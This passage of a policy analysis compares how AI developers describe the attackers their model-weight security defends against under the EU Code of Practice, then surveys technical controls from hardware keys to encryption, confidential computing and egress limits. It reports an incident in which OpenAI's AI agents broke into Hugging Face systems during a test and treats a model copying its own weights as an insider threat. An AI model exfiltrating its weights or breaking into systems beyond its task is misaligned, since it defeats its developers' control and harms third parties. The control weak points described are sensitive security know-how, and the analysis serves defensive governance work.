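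The Code's minimum security requirement changed less than the removal of "SL3" suggests. The Code still requires every signatory to defend against insiders and against outsiders with the resources of a serious criminal group, and these are essentially the attackers in OC3. But it no longer gives signatories a shared description of the security needed to stop them.

Appendix 4 doesn't fill that gap, because its controls come from several RAND levels. Multi-factor authentication is an SL1 control and a bug bounty an SL2 control, while confidential computing and integrity tests for staff first appear at SL4. RAND's SL3 also requires two independent layers of defence and suppliers whose security is as good as the company's own, but none of the Code's 25 objectives specifically covers either requirement. A signatory that implemented every listed measure could therefore exceed SL3 in some respects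 and fall short of it in others.

### METR's template before and after

METR's sample framework for developers shows how the change could affect a company's own framework. METR based the April 2025 version on the third draft of the Code and the August version on the final Code.

The April version, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, commits the hypothetical developer to "at least the RAND SL3 security goal" for its unreleased weights. It gives sample controls, such as a registry of copies and 256-bit encryption. If the developer reasonably foresees OC4-level attackers, it must aim for at least SL4.

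In the August version, the developer first defines its own security goal and then commits to protections that uphold the Code's objectives "and/or industry best practices, like RAND's SL3 and RAND's SL4". Because of the "and/or", a developer could adopt this sentence without committing to either level. METR replaced the April version's sample controls with a list of the objectives and a space for the developer to describe its goal and controls.

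The August version of the template still requires SL3 before the developer builds a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own or give non-experts substantial help with chemical or biological weapons. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, though, the requirement fell from "SL4+" to SL3 "or higher". The Code may not be the reason for the change. METR says the Code does not prescribe these tiers, and both versions of the template warn that the security measures for SL4 and above "have not yet been developed".

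If a developer had copied the April text, readers could have compared its commitment with RAND's published description of SL3. Under the August text, the commitment depends on what the developer writes in the blank space.

### A fixed level or a goal of one's own

RAND makes the best case for a common level. Many general security frameworks let each organisation define its own requirements, and RAND accepts that this is reasonable when a company is mainly responsible for its own economic well-being. But without a common reference, organisations can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what it takes to stop the same attacker, which is a problem when a breach could harm the public. The Code exists because of risks to the public, so the argument applies to it. A fixed level would also leave signatories less freedom to choose a goal they already meet.

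RAND did not design its levels as law. It expected the benchmarks to need corrections, and it left open which models need which level. A legal duty to meet SL3 would have bound European companies to one organisation's judgement in 2024. The AI Office would also have had to decide what counts as "equivalent", even though RAND's own experts disagreed about the details.

SL3 is also rather coarse. RAND grouped insiders with criminal groups because defending against them costs about the same, but the protections only partly overlap. A company that falls short of SL3 might be weak against one and strong against the other, and readers couldn't tell which from the level alone. RAND's 38 attack vectors also don't include a model copying its own weights, which the Code treats as an insider threat, so the third draft had to add it separately. A signatory that sets its own goal can address each of these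 attackers individually.

These are good reasons to let companies choose their controls, which the third draft already allowed, but weaker reasons to give up a common way to describe attackers. The Code could have let signatories set their own goals and still required them to add a few sentences saying which of RAND's five classes, or an equivalent, each named attacker belongs to.

Anyone comparing companies currently has to work out whether their different descriptions refer to the same attackers. If one developer says it defends against "sophisticated non-state attackers", another against "organised cybercriminals and corporate spies", and a third cites SL3, all three may mean the same thing, or the first may mean a much weaker group than the third. The AI Office can check the Model Reports and ask if the answer isn't there, but the public usually has only the summary. The third draft would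 also have helped the public here, because it required public copies of frameworks and Model Reports to describe security "with the greatest level of detail possible given the state of science", apart from redactions for security and commercial secrets.

If the Code had kept SL3, an outside expert who doubted a company's claim could have compared its published controls with RAND's benchmark and asked about the differences. With a self-defined goal, the expert first has to establish what the company is claiming. The comparison would still not have been easy under SL3, because companies would have judged for themselves whether they met it, and some might have been wrong.

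## Which attackers developers say they defend against

Measure 6.1 of the Code requires a signatory to name the attackers it defends against and to show in its framework when security must get stronger. Neither Anthropic's scaling policy nor OpenAI's two frameworks fully meet both requirements. The fullest list of attackers from either company is one Anthropic published in May 2025 and left out when it rewrote its policy nine months later.

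For this measure, "matched" means that a developer names non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers it expects, clearly enough for a reader to tell who is included.

### Anthropic's list of May 2025

Anthropic used to organise its policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that grew stricter as models became more capable. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), ASL-2 security had to stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 security had to protect the weights against most attackers, and Anthropic specified which attackers this included.

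| In scope for ASL-3 | Out of scope for ASL-3 |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime | State programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for example with new attack methods or through a compromised insider |
| Terrorist organisations | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can build new attacks from zero-days |
| Corporate espionage teams | Insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights |
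| Other employees | Insiders working for a state |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | |

Anthropic left out the states and the ten or so groups because it expected testing to confirm that an ASL-3 model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. A government that can already make biological weapons gains little from a model that is dangerous because it helps people with an undergraduate science degree make them. That reasoning is sound for the government's own use, but a state could also give stolen weights to the people the model does help, or have the weights stolen by them.

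Version 2.2 also widened the exclusion for insiders, which had previously covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026). In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic argues that the kind of weapons catastrophe it had in mind would require large numbers of people to have an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) than through theft. It also argues that few employees could steal the weights. But a single employee who stole the weights and posted them online would give everyone a model whose safeguards they could remove.

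Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy matches the Code on outsiders, because its list of attackers easily covers the outside team that the Code sets as a minimum. Anthropic was also unusually frank about which state attacks it did not try to stop. The policy falls short on insiders because it leaves out the people with the most access and AI models, both of which the Code includes. It is therefore graded as partly matched, and would have matched fully if it had listed those two groups among the attackers it defends against.

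The estimate of ten groups is probably out of date. The security lab Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The successful attacks used zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases, though none worked on a fully hardened target. OpenAI restricts access to these abilities, but openly available models are only months behind. Many more groups may soon be able to build attacks from zero-days, and most of them won't have a state's resources. Anthropic excluded only groups with both that ability and a state's resources, so these new groups would be in scope. Defending against the same list of attackers would then require much stronger security than it did in 2025.

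Version 2.2 required ASL-3 security once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If the company couldn't meet the standard immediately, it could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If it couldn't do that either, it promised to delete the weights. It also promised not to train an equally or more capable model until ASL-3 security was ready.

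Anthropic said the next level, ASL-4, would protect against theft by states. It planned to describe ASL-4 in a later update but replaced the whole policy before doing so.

### What the 2026 rewrite changed

Anthropic released version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and has revised it several times since. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The main change is that Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The thresholds in the two versions are similar but not identical, so the rows below are approximate.

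| When models can... | Version 2.2: required security | Version 3.4: Anthropic's own plan | Version 3.4: recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Help well-resourced teams develop new ones | ASL-4 expected | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security roughly in line with RAND SL4 |
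| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | At least ASL-4 | Ambitious security research; central logs of AI development, which AI checks for threats | Roughly SL4, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

For the least dangerous of these models, Anthropic plans to defend against organised crime and corporate spies under its ASL-3 standard, but it recommends that the industry take precautions only against opportunistic thieves.

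The order reverses at the higher thresholds. Anthropic now says the industry as a whole will probably need SL4, which is aimed at state attackers, but writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For its own models that could help develop new biological weapons, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3. If it applies only ASL-3, its protections would still not be designed to stop a state that targets Anthropic, even when the company has a model that such a state might badly want.

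Anthropic recommends that developers protect themselves against the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. Developers or states inside such a regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. No such regime exists, so this exception has no effect for now. If one were created, deciding which attackers to defend against would require judging which governments keep their agreements.

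SL4 looks low for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic says developers should be able to argue that stealing the weights would not help even teams backed by top-tier states to cause a catastrophe. But RAND designed SL4 for those states' ordinary operations and SL5 for their top-priority ones, and stealing a model that can replace a leading company's research staff would probably be a top priority. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had called ASL-4 a minimum at this threshold and expected that it might need more security.

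Anthropic's plan for these models includes "moonshot" research into unprecedented security against the world's best-resourced attackers. By April 2026, the company had launched the research projects and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals. This suggests Anthropic takes the threat seriously, but launching research doesn't establish a level of protection. Anthropic also describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets, not hard commitments.

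Anthropic still makes some firmer promises. It must either maintain the protections it describes in its Risk Reports or report noteworthy changes. The reports must also discuss whether its models have crossed the thresholds and, where relevant, whether it is meeting the matching industry recommendation. Readers may therefore learn that Anthropic has fallen short of SL4, but the policy does not automatically require it to stop.

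Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy partly matches the Code of Practice on which attackers to defend against. ASL-3 had a published definition in 2025, and Anthropic links to its announcement of those protections, but the policy itself no longer lists the attackers, so readers have to assume that the old list still applies. The policy also partly matches the Code on when protection must increase, because its thresholds are clear but the extra security Anthropic commits to above ASL-3 is not.

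Anthropic could meet Measure 6.1 without promising SL4 if it restored its 2025 list of attackers, expanded it to cover all insiders and the company's own models, and named the states it expects attacks from. It may have done this elsewhere, because it writes that it will address legal duties beyond the policy in separate documents.

### The argument over acting alone

Anthropic justifies rewriting its policy by arguing that catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do. The old policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whether or not others did the same. Anthropic argues that if it paused to do so while competitors carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen, but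 considers it likely enough to prepare for.

As the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the promise Anthropic gave up dates from the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level.

Holden Karnofsky defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but argued that the old policy was never as binding as it looked. Anthropic could always revise it, and had warned from the start that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

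Critics can accept all of that and still object to the new policy. Under the old one, Anthropic would have had to change a published rule and explain why if it wanted to carry on without ASL-4 security, and employees, journalists and regulators would have noticed. The new policy has no such rule. A commitment made in advance is also most useful when competition makes it hard to keep, which is when Anthropic now wants to be free to reconsider.

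The defence is stronger for pauses than for security. A pause gives competitors time to catch up, whereas better security keeps them from catching up by stealing the weights. A developer therefore gets some of the benefit of its own security spending even if no one else spends anything. RAND's higher security levels still put a developer at some competitive disadvantage, because they slow research by limiting how many people can work freely with the weights.

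Anthropic's argument is stronger when several companies have models of about the same quality, because a thief who cannot steal one company's model can try another's. If Anthropic reached SL4 while a competitor with an equally dangerous model stayed at SL2, Anthropic's model would be much harder to steal, but the public would be only slightly safer. If Anthropic had the only such model, whether a thief could get one would depend on Anthropic's security.

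Anthropic's commitments about competitors partly follow this logic. They distinguish three situations:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed.
- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and again delay if necessary.
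- If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The most likely situation is probably that a few companies have comparable models and only some of them protect their weights well. In that case, only the last and weakest of these commitments would apply. The two that involve delays also don't cover models that can help develop new biological weapons but cannot yet automate AI research. For those models, Anthropic says it remains free to pause and would strongly consider doing so.

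The collective-action argument doesn't work under the Code, because a signatory that expects states to attack can't leave them out of its Security Goal on the grounds that its competitors do. Commitment 6 exempts models that are less capable than one anyone can download, but it has no exemption for cases where a thief could more easily steal a comparable model from another developer.

### OpenAI's goals and its unnamed adversaries

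In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI says its security measures are meant to protect model weights, training data and customer data from "unauthorized access, disclosure, or compromise", and to keep them confidential, intact and available. These goals are general enough to apply to almost any company's sensitive data. The Code's Security Goal is about who the attackers are, but OpenAI names no attacker outside the company.

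OpenAI lists measures under the heading "Insider threats", one of the three groups of attackers that the Code of Practice requires developers to address. The measures include screening and training staff, monitoring for unusual activity, and sandboxing models. OpenAI does not say whether they are meant to stop a careless employee, a spy with access to the weights, or both.

The same framework has three risk tiers for each of three areas: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and loss of control. At the top cyber tier, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The security chapter doesn't refer to the tiers. OpenAI writes that it takes a "risk-based approach" to allocating security resources, which may well mean that more capable models get better protection, but the framework doesn't specify how security changes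 from one tier to the next.

OpenAI's public summary of its framework describes attackers only vaguely and includes no criteria for when protection must increase. Its full framework under the Code may describe the attackers more specifically and include such criteria.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) is much clearer on timing. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical.

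| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits zero-days in many hardened critical systems by itself, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
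| AI self-improvement | Equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

At its High threshold, OpenAI requires security controls in all three categories. For self-improvement, these controls are the only safeguard required at High, because OpenAI wants to make progress on security before research speeds up further. At Critical, it promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

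OpenAI makes clear when its obligations change, and the consequence at Critical is severe, but it is less clear what the security should achieve. OpenAI writes that its practices are "designed to protect against external and internal adversaries". That covers every adversary, from an amateur with a downloaded hacking tool to a foreign intelligence agency. The High standard consists of practices such as threat modelling, layered defences and independent audits, which a company could carry out with either attacker in mind.

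It is also slightly unclear whether OpenAI is committing to these controls. OpenAI calls the appendix that contains them "illustrative" and warns that the safeguards in it are not a definitive list, but it introduces the security practices by saying that it "will require" them for High models. These practices should probably be read as requirements, since the warning applies to the whole appendix and the rest of the appendix does consist of examples.

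*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, describes a similar problem with the safeguards against misuse, where it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". For security, part of the missing information is which attackers the controls should stop. If OpenAI said that High controls should stop organised criminals, an expert could at least ask whether they would.

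OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is vague about which attackers OpenAI defends against, and it partly matches the EU Code of Practice on timing. It isn't a full match because OpenAI promised to work out the standard for the Critical level later.

### Astra and the missing Critical standard

The critique also described the Critical threshold for cybersecurity as sounding "extremely high". OpenAI reached it less than 17 months after publishing the framework.

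On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was still in development. It said it was introducing stricter controls, including "enhanced model weight protections and encryption", and pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them. OpenAI was already dealing with an incident in which its AI agents, while taking a cybersecurity test, had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

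Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company required its strictest security for all work involving Astra. Some training and testing met the new requirements and continued, but a significant number of other workloads were still on hold, as was the company's largest planned training run of this kind.

OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August after putting the new requirements in place. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical, and released Astra two days later.

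Whether this was the halt OpenAI had promised depends on when it had a Critical standard. On the most favourable reading, the stricter controls were that standard, and work that met them could continue. But on 18 August OpenAI described requirements it had "defined and started implementing" over the preceding weeks, and it had let some work with Astra continue. None of the three announcements sets out a Critical security standard as the 2025 framework does for High. Outsiders can see that OpenAI slowed down, at considerable sacrifice by its own account, but they can't tell exactly what it had to achieve before speeding up again.

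The announcements also focus on what Astra might do for a malicious user or on its own initiative, the two routes to severe cyber harm that OpenAI says its safeguards must cover. The main safeguards OpenAI describes for malicious users are refusals, classifiers and action against abusive accounts. These would do little to stop someone with a stolen copy, though a thief could count as a malicious user. OpenAI separately reports encryption and tighter access controls for Astra's checkpoints, the saved copies of its weights, but doesn't say who these measures are meant to keep out.

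OpenAI could easily specify which attackers its security should stop. When it assesses how people might misuse Astra for biological weapons, it distinguishes lone attackers, non-state groups, state programmes, insiders and autonomous agents. Applying these categories to theft of model weights would satisfy Measure 6.1 almost completely. A sentence such as "At High, our security should stop non-state groups and all insiders, including our own models; at Critical, it should also stop state programmes" would match the measure and also show readers when protection has to increase.

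OpenAI said in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring together its new safeguards across training and deployment. The revised framework would be the obvious place to state which attackers OpenAI defends against.

### Google DeepMind's recommended levels

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale to describe attackers. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended a security level for each capability threshold. It recommended SL2 for models that could seriously help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation, SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that can fully automate it.

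Each RAND level corresponds to a published class of attacker, so a developer that assigns these levels to model capabilities states both which attackers it defends against and when protection must rise. This also makes it easy to find where a commitment falls short of the Code. Google DeepMind recommended SL2 for models that could help with biological weapons, but SL2 is not meant to stop insiders or a well-funded team that concentrates on one target, so the recommendation was below what the Code requires of every signatory.

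Google may protect its weights far better than SL2 requires, since it runs some of the world's largest data centres and has long dealt with attacks by states. But it only recommends security levels and does not commit to meeting any of them. Google DeepMind addressed its recommendations to the industry as a whole and warned that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic moved to a similar position in 2026.

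Google DeepMind's September 2025 text partly matches the Code on which attackers to defend against and when. A commitment to "maintain at least SL3 for all covered models, and SL4 once they can automate AI research" would have matched on both, provided that Google DeepMind also counted its own models among the insiders RAND describes.

### Shorter statements from other developers

Microsoft, xAI and Meta also described their security in 2025, before California required the largest developers to publish frameworks. Their documents are therefore more useful as examples of wording than as guides to the companies' current positions.

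| Document | What the developer wrote about attackers | Grade for Measure 6.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | High-risk models get protection against most cybercrime groups and insider threats | Partly matched: no clear position on states |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Security should prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical model information | Partly matched: covers outsiders but does not specify insiders |
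| Meta, Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Security should prevent hacking and exfiltration, at the critical level as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable | Vague: describes the attack, not the attacker |

Microsoft's commitment was the shortest and came closest to meeting the Code's security objective. It omitted only whether Microsoft expected attacks from states and which states it intended to stop.

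A company might have a good reason not to say which attackers it defends against. If it announces that it cannot stop a targeted operation by a state, it tells every intelligence agency that an attack is worth trying. Anthropic announced this in 2025, though the agencies had probably already assumed it. Naming only the attackers a company does defend against is less risky, because "organised criminals and our own staff" reveals nothing about keys, networks or guards. The Code also lets signatories share sensitive details only with the AI Office. Security may justify silence about the strongest states, but it is a poor reason for not naming criminals and insiders, whom every signatory has to include among the attackers it defends against.

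## Protection of weights in storage, in use and over the network

Fourteen of the Code's 25 objectives cover the technical and physical barriers between an attacker and the weights. Four apply to the company's networks and computers in general, six to the weights themselves, and four to the internal software that can access them.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published in May 2025 with the model Claude Opus 4, describes the company's barriers. Anthropic applied ASL-3 protection to the model as a precaution, as it had not yet determined that the model needed it. The report describes the main items among "more than 100 new controls" that Anthropic added to its existing ones. At the time, 5.2% of the company's employees worked on security or related tasks. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) names ten notable controls on the weights, and the August edition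 repeats them.

OpenAI's May 2026 framework has a table with four rows, which follow the Code's headings on weights, interfaces, insiders and assurance. A sentence above the table covers the Code's remaining heading, general security, by mentioning "layered controls addressing network, device, and personnel risks".

Anthropic's 2025 report divides a theft into three stages. The attacker first gets in through an employee's device, a supplier's software, a building or a cloud server, then turns that limited access into access to the weights, and finally moves the weights out. The attacker has to succeed at every stage, so a company can tolerate some weakness at one stage if its defenses at the others hold.

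### Entering the network

The simplest way for an attacker to get into a developer's network is to log in as an employee. The first objective in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is to prevent unauthorised network access. The measures listed include strong passwords, multi-factor authentication and a separate network for guests. They also include 802.1x, a standard that requires a device to prove its identity before it can connect, and "zero trust architecture", in which each system checks every request, even those from inside the office.

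Some kinds of multi-factor authentication resist phishing much better than others. If an employee types a password and a six-digit code into a fake login page, the attacker can pass both to the real site within seconds. A hardware security key prevents this by signing a message tied to the site's address, so a signature given to the fake page doesn't work on the real one. Anthropic uses these keys. The keys also help a lot with the Code's second objective, reducing the risk from social engineering, for which the only listed measure is email filtering. Filtering works only if the filter recognises the malicious message, whereas a key works even if the employee is fooled. A key would not help if an attacker telephoned a member of staff and talked them into approving a request.

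After login, the employee's computer receives a token that keeps the session open, and an attacker who steals the token doesn't need the key. To limit this risk, Anthropic requires accounts with special privileges in its cloud systems to log in again every hour, and its sensitive systems reject operations from outside approved network locations, even with a valid token. An attacker who controls an employee's laptop could still act from an approved location while the employee is logged in. Anthropic also separates systems of different sensitivity, so that breaking into one doesn't automatically open the rest.

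OpenAI lists multi-factor authentication among its access controls for weights but doesn't specify which kind. It also trains its staff regularly. This training may well cover phishing, but the framework doesn't describe its content.

### Employees' computers

The Code lists rules on removable media under its objective on malware, and regular software updates under its objective on software flaws.

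Anthropic's main control here is allowlisting, which means that a computer runs only programs the company has approved. Ordinary antivirus software, by contrast, looks for programs known to be harmful and lets everything else run. Anthropic writes in its February report that allowlisting can block malware however it arrives. In its 2025 report, it claimed only that the allowlist, together with detection software, blocks "less sophisticated malware". The 2025 claim is more accurate, because a skilled attacker can exploit a flaw in an approved program, such as the browser, without needing to install anything.

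Updates fix known flaws in approved programs. Anthropic's plans from October 2024, which it called non-binding, were to update devices automatically and restrict access for any that lacked a critical patch. It said many of the measures in those plans were already in place. The 2025 report mentions monitoring device health, which could serve the same purpose, but doesn't describe a patching routine.

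An allowlist also stops a program on a USB stick from running, but it doesn't stop someone from copying files onto the stick. Anthropic's reports of 2025 and February 2026 contain no rule for removable media.

Anthropic goes further than these objectives on software from outside suppliers. It scans the outside code its programs depend on, verifies packages before using them, and checks digital signatures when it builds software. These checks guard against attackers who tamper with a popular software library, which could get them into hundreds of companies at once as each installs the malicious code itself.

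### Keeping track of copies

A widely used model exists in many copies. Training produces a series of checkpoints, and each group of servers that runs the model for customers needs its own copy. In February 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6 through its own service and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It also supplied versions of Claude for national security work on Amazon's separate clouds for secret and top-secret material.

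The Code calls for accountability over every stored copy of the weights and lists a registry of devices and locations as a measure. With a registry, the security team knows what to guard, which servers to update first, and what to delete when the company retires a model, though the registry itself doesn't block theft. It fails when copies go unrecorded, such as when an engineer makes a temporary copy for an experiment and forgets it on a server that nobody watches.

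Anthropic's cloud systems block weights from being written to storage "outside our security perimeter", and only approved devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems containing weights. These two controls match the Code's objective of preventing copying to unmanaged devices. They are arguably better than the alert the Code lists, which may arrive after copying has begun. They only partly match the accountability objective, because they don't count the copies inside the perimeter.

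OpenAI's table contains no registry. It mentions "detailed logging" of access, but such a log can miss forgotten copies.

In 2024 Anthropic planned to place fake model weights in its systems as honeypots, which are decoys that look valuable to an intruder. Employees have no reason to open them, so any attempt to do so strongly suggests a break-in. The 2025 report confirms that Anthropic uses honeypots but does not specify whether they include fake weights.

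### Encryption and its keys

Encryption scrambles the weights so that only someone with the key can read them. The Code requires at least 256-bit security for weights in storage and in transit. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, which is too many to guess, so an attacker would try to steal the key instead.

That makes the place where the company keeps the key more important than its length. If the key sits in a file beside the weights, a thief simply takes both. The Code therefore lists a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip inside a computer. In a typical arrangement:

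1. The company encrypts the weights with one key, and then encrypts that key so that only the TPM in a particular machine can unlock it.
2. When the machine starts, the TPM records measurements of the software that loads.
3. The TPM unlocks the key only if the measurements match the approved ones.

Encryption makes the weights unreadable to a thief who pulls out the drive, finds an old backup or taps a cable between two data centres. It does not protect them if the attacker takes over the machine after it has started, because the machine is allowed to use the key and a malicious program with enough control can make the same request as the legitimate program.

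A developer with thousands of servers may prefer to keep the master keys in a central service with its own protected hardware, which could qualify under the Code as a replacement for the TPM.

OpenAI states that it uses encryption "at rest and in transit", which covers both situations the Code names. It doesn't specify key strength or mention hardware for the keys. Anthropic's 2025 report is even less specific. It lists encryption among its network security measures without stating whether this covers stored weights, weights in transit or both, and the ten controls in the February report don't include it. Both companies very likely encrypt their weights, but in these texts neither discloses where it keeps the keys, which a good attacker would want to know first.

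### Weights in memory

A server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so the Code has one objective for storing the decrypted weights temporarily and another for the weights while the model is running.

For temporary storage, the Code lists decrypting weights only to "non-persistent memory", which loses its contents when the power goes off, so that no unencrypted copy remains on a drive. Developers can easily leave one there by accident. An operating system may move data from full memory to a disk, and a crashed program may save its memory so that engineers can find the fault. Engineers may also keep a decrypted copy on a local drive because loading terabytes from central storage is slow. Neither OpenAI's table nor Anthropic's list of ten controls deals with temporary copies.

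Even if temporary files are handled perfectly, the weights remain readable in memory while the model runs. Anyone with full control of the operating system can normally read that memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, the hardware encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. The data stay protected even if an attacker has compromised the operating system.

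Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* lists three properties of the protected area, called a trusted execution environment. The operating system can't read the environment's memory. Programmers' usual tools for pausing or observing a program don't work inside it. The environment can also produce a signed proof, called an attestation, that it is running the expected code.

The attestation makes the technique useful for weights. The protected area starts with a small program and no weights. It sends its signed proof to the service that holds the keys, which checks the signature and compares the program with the approved version. The service sends the key only if both checks pass, over a connection that ends inside the protected area. If an administrator, or an employee of the cloud company whose machines the developer is renting, has changed even one line of the program, the service doesn't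 send the key.

Confidential computing has weak points. The approved program may contain a flaw, which attestation would not reveal because it only confirms that the approved program is running. Attackers with physical access may be able to interfere with the chip or measure signals it gives off. Large models are also harder to protect. Anthropic's paper puts the largest at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, far more than one chip can hold, so the protection has to cover many chips and the links between them.

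OpenAI's table doesn't mention confidential computing. Anthropic has explained it well in public, but does not include it in the ten controls.

### Data centres and offices

Someone with physical access to a server can remove a drive, plug in a device or attach a probe. The Code therefore asks signatories to restrict data centres and other sensitive workplaces to the staff who are needed there, and to inspect them regularly for unauthorised people or devices. Encryption makes a stolen drive much less useful, but it doesn't help against a hidden device that records what an administrator types.

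OpenAI says it protects the physical security of its hosting infrastructure with "access controls and inspections", the two measures that the Code lists. Of the 14 objectives, OpenAI's text most clearly matches the one on physical security.

Anthropic reports "layered office security, monitoring, and guest management", along with secure destruction of old storage media. Its 2024 plans also included regular sweeps for surveillance equipment and staged attempts to break in. These measures mainly concern offices, but the weights are in data centres. The 2025 report requires outside partners who run Anthropic's models to have equivalent security. It gives a long list of controls, such as audit logs, separation from other customers' systems and protection against insiders, but doesn't mention guards, locks or inspections. Large cloud companies usually protect their buildings well, so this is probably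 a gap in the report rather than in the actual security.

According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's report gave the growing number of data centers as one reason weight security will get harder. New computing capacity comes from several providers whose security varies in maturity.

### People and programs with access

In the Code, "interfaces" to the weights are the internal tools that give people and programs the access they need, such as the program that loads a model onto its chips or a research tool for studying what happens inside the model. A hardened interface allows only a few operations, so a researcher might be able to run an experiment on the model and see the result but not copy the weights file. Non-hardened access is more like having a command line on the server, where a single command can copy the file.

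Customers use models through an API, which also separates them from the weights. This separation mattered in April 2026, when contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key. The key let them query Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's strongest models at the time, for about two weeks, but it didn't let them copy the model. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and reported that nobody had accessed the weights.

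Anthropic uses two-party control for employee access to model weights. An employee who needs access identifies themselves with a physical security key and gives a reason, and a second person has to approve the request at that moment. One stolen account or one dishonest employee is therefore not enough to gain access. The permission expires automatically after a limited time, which addresses a common problem in large companies, where people keep access long after the project they needed it for has ended. The Code's listed measure would catch such leftover access only at the next check, up to six months later.

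Two-party control fails if the second person approves requests out of habit, if the two people collude, or if an attacker takes over both accounts. More seriously, it only covers requests by people. Servers load weights day and night, and nobody could approve each request. An attacker may therefore try to change a program that already has access instead of targeting employees.

The main defence is to review changes to such programs, and the Code has an objective for this. Anthropic requires additional reviews of "some changes" to the code repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure. Programmers must sign their changes cryptographically, and a named team is responsible for each critical part. Claude helps to review routine changes. These controls are sensible, but the word "some" leaves unclear which changes get only an ordinary review.

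OpenAI gives "multi-party approval" as an example of its access controls for weights. It limits interface access to "authorized personnel" and reviews the access controls regularly. It does not specify which requests need a second person's approval, how often it reviews the controls, or how it authorises programs to access the weights. Neither company publishes how many employees can access the weights directly. The Code doesn't require them to, but the figure would be informative and would probably not help an attacker much.

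### Slowing the weights on their way out

An attacker who has passed all of these barriers and can read the weights on one of the developer's servers still has to transfer the file out. Limits on outgoing data, called egress limits, make this harder because the file is large.

The time a copy takes is its size divided by the speed of the connection. As an illustration, take a model whose weights fill two terabytes, which is 16 trillion bits:

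| Outgoing speed | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | About 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | About 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | About 44 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | About 18.5 days |

If the security team needs a day to notice and block the transfer, a thief with the fastest connection will already have all the weights. With a limit of 10 megabits per second, the thief will have about 108 gigabytes, or roughly 5% of the weights, which is useless without the rest. The limit doesn't stop the theft by itself, but it gives other controls, such as log analysis and alerts, 18 days to work instead of 27 minutes.

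A low bandwidth limit is feasible because text contains little data. Ten megabits per second can carry roughly 300,000 tokens (word fragments) per second, enough for a few thousand conversations at once. Images and video need much more bandwidth.

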